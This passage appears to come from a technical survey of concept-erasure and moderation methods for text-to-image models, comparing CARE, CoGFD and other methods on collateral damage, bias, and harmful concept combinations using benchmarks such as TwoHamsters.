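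CARE, a steering method from Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, makes the trade-off easier to see. It builds on AdaVD, which acts on the value vectors in the cross-attention layers. If $t$ is the value vector for the target and $v$ is one from the user's prompt, AdaVD computes

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

where $\delta$ is a gate that opens when $v$ points in nearly the same direction as $t$. This removes everything the prompt shares with the target, including features common to all cartoon characters. CARE therefore records the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts, stores them as the rows of a matrix $B$, and replaces $t$ in the subtraction with

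$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that retained concepts use heavily. A large $\gamma$ makes CARE behave like AdaVD, and a small $\gamma$ protects the retained concepts more.

Suppose the first number in a value vector represents features that all cartoon characters share, and the second represents features specific to Snoopy. The target, Snoopy, is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a retained character is $(1, 0)$, and the gate is 1. AdaVD moves the retained character by 0.80. CARE moves it by only 0.41 when that character is the only row of $B$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. But AdaVD reduces Snoopy's vector to zero, while CARE leaves $(0.45, -0.20)$, about half its original length.

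The next table shows the results when Snoopy and Mickey Mouse are both targets. Lower CLIP scores mean better erasure, and lower FIDs mean less change to the retained concepts.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey, CLIP score | SpongeBob, FID | Pikachu, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.51 | 26.57 | – | – | – | – |
| AdaVD | 20.29 | 19.93 | 9.34 | 5.84 | 2.41 | 6.43 |
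| CARE | 19.45 | 22.55 | 7.47 | 4.98 | 2.18 | 5.34 |

CARE preserves all four retained concepts better than AdaVD and removes Snoopy more thoroughly, but it lowers Mickey's score by only 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 for AdaVD. With Snoopy as the only target, CARE is better on every measure. Adding SpongeBob as a third target leaves Mickey's score almost unchanged, at 22.56. Upman and colleagues copied the AdaVD figures from earlier work, so the smallest differences mean little, but the gap in Mickey's erasure is large enough to matter.

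### What surrounds nudity

Concepts that resemble nudity include swimwear, classical art and medical images, and they raise different problems. Swimwear images share bare skin and poses with nude images but don't show nudity. Some safeguards also depend on the model's ability to draw swimwear. SLD, for example, can put a nude figure in a bikini only if the model can still draw bikinis.

When the target is nudity, a classical nude or a diagram of a breast examination contains the target itself, so a safeguard that removes all nudity would also alter images of the *Venus de Milo*. The operator has to decide which nudity to allow, and the safeguard then has to respond to context, such as marble or a medical label. Using such images as retained concepts in CARE could weaken the suppression of nudity, because the method would then protect much of what makes an image nude.

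EraseBench includes several pairs of this kind: nudity with the *Venus de Milo*, bikinis with gymnastic attire, fights with boxing, and blood with veins. Its summary score for these pairs combines how well a method removes the target, how well it removes paraphrases of the target, and how well it preserves the similar concept. In the group that contains nudity, UCE scores 62.6 out of 100, AdvUnlearn 58.3 and Receler 56.3. A middling score could mean that the model no longer generates the statue or that it still generates nudity, which are opposite failures.

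Editing can also fail to remove the target concept. In EMMA's examples, a model edited with CA to remove sexual content still produced explicit pictures from the harmless prompt "intimacy".

### Pictures of women and other groups

EMMA measures whether erasure changes who appears in images when the prompt doesn't specify. It uses images generated from matched prompts about "a person", "a man" and "a woman". Its gender score is the similarity between the "person" and "man" images minus the similarity between the "person" and "woman" images, so a positive score means the model's default person looks more like a man than a woman.

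Measured with CLIP similarity, the score was 0.005 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing harm categories raised it to between 0.006 with UCE and 0.011 with CA. Results were mixed on a second measure, which compares the structure of images. The original model scored 0.051, CA and MACE raised the score to 0.062 and 0.054, and ESD and UCE lowered it to 0.046 and 0.044. The differences are small and rest on 15 sets of prompts, so this is weak evidence that removing unsafe concepts makes the default person more male.

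The results for ethnicity are no clearer. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia write that ESD consistently amplifies ethnic bias, but in their table ESD's bias scores are equal to or lower than the original model's in every domain. When the targets were harm categories, UCE raised the bias score for White versus Asian people from 0.021 to 0.035 and slightly lowered the score for White versus Black people.

These scores don't measure whether a request for a woman still produces a good picture. The damage may be uneven, because in Schramowski and colleagues' test with country names, the unguarded model produced nudity especially often for Japan. A safeguard against nudity would have to alter far more of the pictures for Japan, so any distortions it introduced would mostly affect depictions of Japanese people.

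### From cartoon characters to harms

The general pattern probably holds for harm categories too, since EMMA finds more damage to look-alikes than to unrelated objects in both settings. But studies disagree on whether removing unsafe content damages similar concepts more than removing other targets does. In Moon and colleagues' tests, ESD kept 57% of the original model's ability to draw the nearest words when it removed a character, but only 20% when it removed the three unsafe targets. MACE kept 66% and 22%, respectively. In EMMA, however, ESD lowered scores by 20 percentage points for similar objects and by 15 for harmless look-alikes of unsafe content.

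The number of concepts erased at once may explain part of this disagreement, because Moon and colleagues erased three unsafe targets together and EMMA erased one category at a time. The studies also chose different neighbours and training settings. A fairer comparison would use the same method to erase one character, three characters, one harm and three harms in separate runs, and would test neighbours at matched distances from each target.

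Snoopy would be a better stand-in for blood or nudity than for hate, because he looks much the same in every picture, and blood and exposed bodies also have fairly consistent visual features. Hate can't be recognized by a consistent set of visual features, so the words with the nearest embeddings may not describe the benign images most at risk, such as documentary photographs of Nazi rallies.

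## Harm that arises only from a combination of concepts

In some images every object is harmless, and the harm lies in how the objects relate. A safeguard that detects or removes concepts on a target list isn't suited to these images, because no single concept in them is the harm. Objects that each belong in an ordinary kitchen or clinic may together suggest drug use. A place of worship beside something its faith forbids can be an insult, and so can a person from an ethnic minority beside an object from a racist caricature. A prompt for both nudity and violence is a different problem, since both concepts are already on the list.

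A steering or erasure method acts on whatever the network associates with a word, not on the category as a policy defines it. Although "hate" and "illegal activity" are both I2P categories, including them in the list may not cover these pictures, because a picture made of harmless parts may have little connection with the word "hate".

### Why a direction or an edit can't isolate a pair

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the directions for two harmless concepts, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and a safeguard uses $a + b$ as the safety direction for the pair. A prompt for the first concept alone has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with that direction. A prompt for both concepts in a scene with two unrelated things, $c$ and $d$, has a cosine of

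$$\frac{(a+b)\cdot(a+b+c+d)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{4}} = \frac{2}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

A gate based on this score can't distinguish the harmless prompt from the harmful one. At the threshold of 0.6 that Kil and colleagues used for adversarial nudity prompts, the gate would open for both, and the safeguard would steer the harmless prompt away from what the user asked for.

Editing a weight matrix runs into a stricter limit, because

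$$W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$$

If an edit to a linear layer leaves the outputs for $a$ and $b$ unchanged, the output for their sum can't change either. This limit is less strict with real text encoders, because a word's embedding depends on the words around it. "Child" in a prompt about wine has a slightly different embedding from "child" in a prompt about a playground, so an edit can affect them differently. But the two embeddings are probably close, so the edit has to be large or the protection will be poor. Adapters trained through the whole network have more freedom, since the network isn't linear.

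Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, measured the damage from erasure using harmless stand-ins that paired an object with a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style. They trained each model until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in images of the erased combination. Before erasure, the classifier recognised 98.8% of objects and styles. After erasure with ESD, it recognised the same object in other styles 47.5% of the time and the same style on other objects 41.1%. UCE did less damage, at 87.3% and 73.1%. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for single targets.

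### How TwoHamsters chose its pairs

The largest test of harmful combinations is TwoHamsters, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, named after an animal that lives safely alone but fights when housed with another. It has about 20,000 prompts, including 5,851 for harmful combinations, 11,702 for one concept alone and 500 for harmless combinations. The harmful ones cover 51 pairs in six categories:

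| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues listed harms from company policies and earlier benchmarks. They then had a language model propose candidate pairs of concepts while role-playing people of different ages, faiths, ethnicities, genders and occupations, to reduce their own cultural blind spots. Experts kept a pair only if each concept complied with the policies on its own and the combination could plausibly convey something harmful.

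To check the prompts, the researchers generated an image from each with FLUX.1 and discarded any prompt whose image CLIP matched better to another concept. Three of the researchers then judged whether each remaining image showed the intended concepts and was harmful or harmless as intended. A vision-language model also assessed the harmful ones, and the researchers looked again wherever its result differed from theirs. They settled each case by majority vote. Their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

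Some of the pairs are debatable, such as playing cards with gambling chips, or a city on fire, which many services would draw. Several of the hateful pairs combine a group of people with an ordinary food that racists have used to mock them. A safeguard that suppressed these pairs completely would stop the model from showing members of that group eating the food, which is also a form of discrimination.

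### Separating "drawn" from "unsafe"

A model that can't draw two things together will look safe on this test, so Zhang and colleagues built an evaluator with three outputs. Two identify the two concepts, and the third classifies the image as safe or unsafe. All three use features from a single CLIP image encoder with fixed weights. An image counts as a failure only if it contains both concepts and is unsafe.

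This gives two defence rates. The overall rate is the share of harmful prompts that don't end in failure. The conditional rate counts only images in which both concepts appear. If $u$ is the share of images with both concepts and $d$ is the conditional rate, then

$$\text{overall defence rate} = 1 - u\,(1-d)$$

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models that generate images from text alone. The table shows six of them.

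| Model | Both concepts drawn | Overall defence | Conditional defence | One concept alone drawn | Harmless pair drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% | 83.1% | 57.6% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% | 90.9% | 89.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 74.0% | 30.8% | 6.5% | 86.1% | 17.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| CogView4 | 94.4% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
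| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest mainly because its images often lack at least one of the two concepts. Such images account for 51.4 of its 58.5 points, while images that show both concepts and are still harmless account for only 7.1. The models that follow prompts better therefore produce more harmful combinations, which Zhang and colleagues see as a conflict between following instructions and safety.

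FLUX.1 fails on nearly all the prompts because the researchers kept only those for which it had already drawn a harmful combination, so its result is of little use for comparing it with the other models. This selection doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 fail on more than 90% of the prompts.

The conditional rates are less certain because Zhang and colleagues trained the evaluator on TwoHamsters itself, where the two concepts in a pair probably appear together almost only in images labelled unsafe. The evaluator may have learned to rate any image containing both as harmful, which would push every conditional rate towards zero. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on TwoHamsters images (0.83) but only moderately on combinations that were not in its training data (0.49).

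### Making the pair a target

One reply is to keep the list and add the pair to it as a target of its own. Nie and colleagues designed a method for this, CoGFD. The operator names one combination, such as a child drinking wine, and two copies of GPT-4 expand it. One proposes other combinations with the same theme and splits each into its parts, and the other checks the result. Training then minimises

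$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

where $m$ is a combination, the $c_i$ are its parts, and $D$ measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from the original model's. The first term falls as the model changes what it draws for the combination, and the second rises if the parts change too. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the first term can never save more than 0.1, and a total drift of about 0.11 in the parts costs just as much.

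CoGFD applies $D$ only to the early, noisiest quarter of the noise levels, which determines which objects appear together. With that restriction, the CLIP score for the erased combination fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for its parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter instead lowered the combination's score only to 31.0. In the test with objects and styles, CoGFD kept 93.7% of objects and 92.2% of styles recognisable, far more than ESD.

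CoGFD did less well on TwoHamsters. Zhang and colleagues applied nine methods to SDXL and tested them on the ten pairs with the most prompts. In the next table, KSCU is an erasure method that focuses on the most important sampling steps, and FID measures the distance from the original model's images.

| Method | Overall defence | Conditional defence | One concept alone drawn | Other pairs drawn | FID |
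|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 6.2% | 95.9% | 88.5% | – |
| Negative prompt | 34.1% | 9.8% | 94.5% | 71.8% | 17.0 |
| ESD | 39.9% | 14.9% | 93.3% | 71.9% | 15.5 |
| UCE | 38.6% | 10.8% | 93.1% | 70.2% | 37.3 |
| RECE | 32.4% | 6.9% | 86.5% | 67.0% | 42.5 |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 13.1% | 91.3% | 71.4% | 12.6 |
| CoGFD | 37.6% | 11.8% | 95.4% | 74.5% | 11.5 |

CoGFD preserves single concepts almost perfectly, but more than 60% of the harmful prompts still succeed. Most of the other methods also leave single concepts largely intact here, whereas ESD damaged them in Nie and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Nie and colleagues kept training until the combination was gone, while none of the methods here came close to removing it. The nine methods tested did not include conditional steering methods such as EBSG and CRG.

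The loss on other pairs may be smaller than it appears. Unedited SDXL drew both concepts for 76.8% of all the harmful prompts and 81.3% of those in this test, so its 88.5% on "other pairs" is surprisingly high. With a baseline of about 80%, the losses would be roughly half as large.

The number of possible pairs is the bigger obstacle. A set of $n$ harmless concepts contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 concepts make 1,225. One person could review these in about 20 hours at a minute each, but 1,000 concepts make 499,500 pairs, which would take about four years of full-time work. Zhang and colleagues give examples of harmful groups of three and four everyday things, and 50 concepts make 19,600 groups of three. A new meme can also quickly make a harmless pair harmful.

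Only a small share of these combinations would be harmful, but each harmful one needs its own edit, and people can express it in many ways. Nie and colleagues collected 100 versions of each of ten themes, such as underage drinking. Erasing one pair with CoGFD lowered the CLIP score on COCO only from 30.90 to 30.74. The drop probably wouldn't stay this small over hundreds of pairs, given that MACE lost about half of the objects it was meant to keep after erasing 64 ordinary targets.

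### Judging the finished image

In principle, a classifier that examines the finished image doesn't need a list of concept pairs, but existing classifiers do poorly. On FLUX.1's harmful images from TwoHamsters, Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught none, LLaVA-Guard (a vision-language model trained for safety checks) caught 46.9% and Q16 caught 52.9%. LLaVA-Guard and Q16 wrongly flagged only about 1% of harmless images, so an operator could add either with little effect on benign prompts, but would still miss about half of the harmful images.

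Retraining helps mainly with pairs the classifier has already seen. Zhang and colleagues raised the detection rate of a classifier called MultiHeaded from 21.5% to 90.6% by retraining it on half of the TwoHamsters samples. When they held out half of the pairs instead, it caught 68.3% of the harmful images for the unseen pairs, so it seems to have learned specific pairs. The published scores imply that about a third of the images it flagged in the first test were harmless, and about half in the second.

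Larger vision-language models might be able to reason about relations they haven't seen before. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in a related setting, where a social media post contains several harmless pictures that together convey something harmful. They used 287 harmful sets of pictures and 287 harmless ones. They trained their own model, MiShield, to name the relevant objects, relate them across the pictures and then give a verdict.

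| Judge | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.7% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% |

The three general models do far better than the moderation model, but those that catch more harmful sets also flag more harmless ones. Their scores may be too high because Lv and colleagues automatically accepted any label on which all three agreed. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell to 58.5% when it received the pictures joined into one, which is closer to checking a single generated image.

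Even with MiShield's error rate, most blocked requests would be harmless in a service where harmful combinations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a judge with the same error rate would catch 92 of them and block about 9,800 harmless ones. Real traffic would contain fewer difficult cases than the test, so there should be fewer false alarms, but their number would have to fall about a hundredfold before most blocked requests were harmful.

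### Reading the whole prompt

The third approach is to have a language model check the whole prompt before the generator produces an image. A prompt often reveals more than the picture does, because it describes what the objects are doing together. The best single filter in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was a text classifier that used only the prompt. It caught 83.1% of the harmful combinations, and 92.1% when combined with Q16.

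The published scores imply that the text classifier also flagged about 177 of the 500 harmless items, or 35%, which would be unacceptable in most services. This error rate is hard to see from the scores because the test contained more than eleven harmful items for every harmless one. A language model that understood the request should do better than a small classifier, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one as a prompt filter.

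Hosted services already check requests this way, but OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no separate figure for combinations. The closest evidence is from TwoHamsters, where OpenAI's earlier GPT Image 2, used through the API, produced a harmful combination for 84% of 510 text prompts. The API's checks may be looser than ChatGPT's, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of the combinations, so the figure doesn't show that language models can't recognise these harms.

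Training data that shows when the same combination of concepts is harmless could reduce the false alarms. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes such data for models that answer questions about images. Each image is paired with one question that is harmful only in combination with that image and another that is harmless. The equivalent for image generation would be a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt that contain the same pair of concepts.

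A language model can also rewrite a harmful prompt instead of refusing it. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) proposes this to remove the unsafe element while keeping the user's constructive intent. For a harmful pair of concepts, the model could drop one or change how the two relate. Either change alters a legitimate request if the model has misread it. A health charity might want a picture of a teenager with a bottle of wine for a campaign against underage drinking, and only the stated purpose distinguishes its prompt from one that glamorises the same scene. The model can take that purpose into account but cannot check whether it is true.
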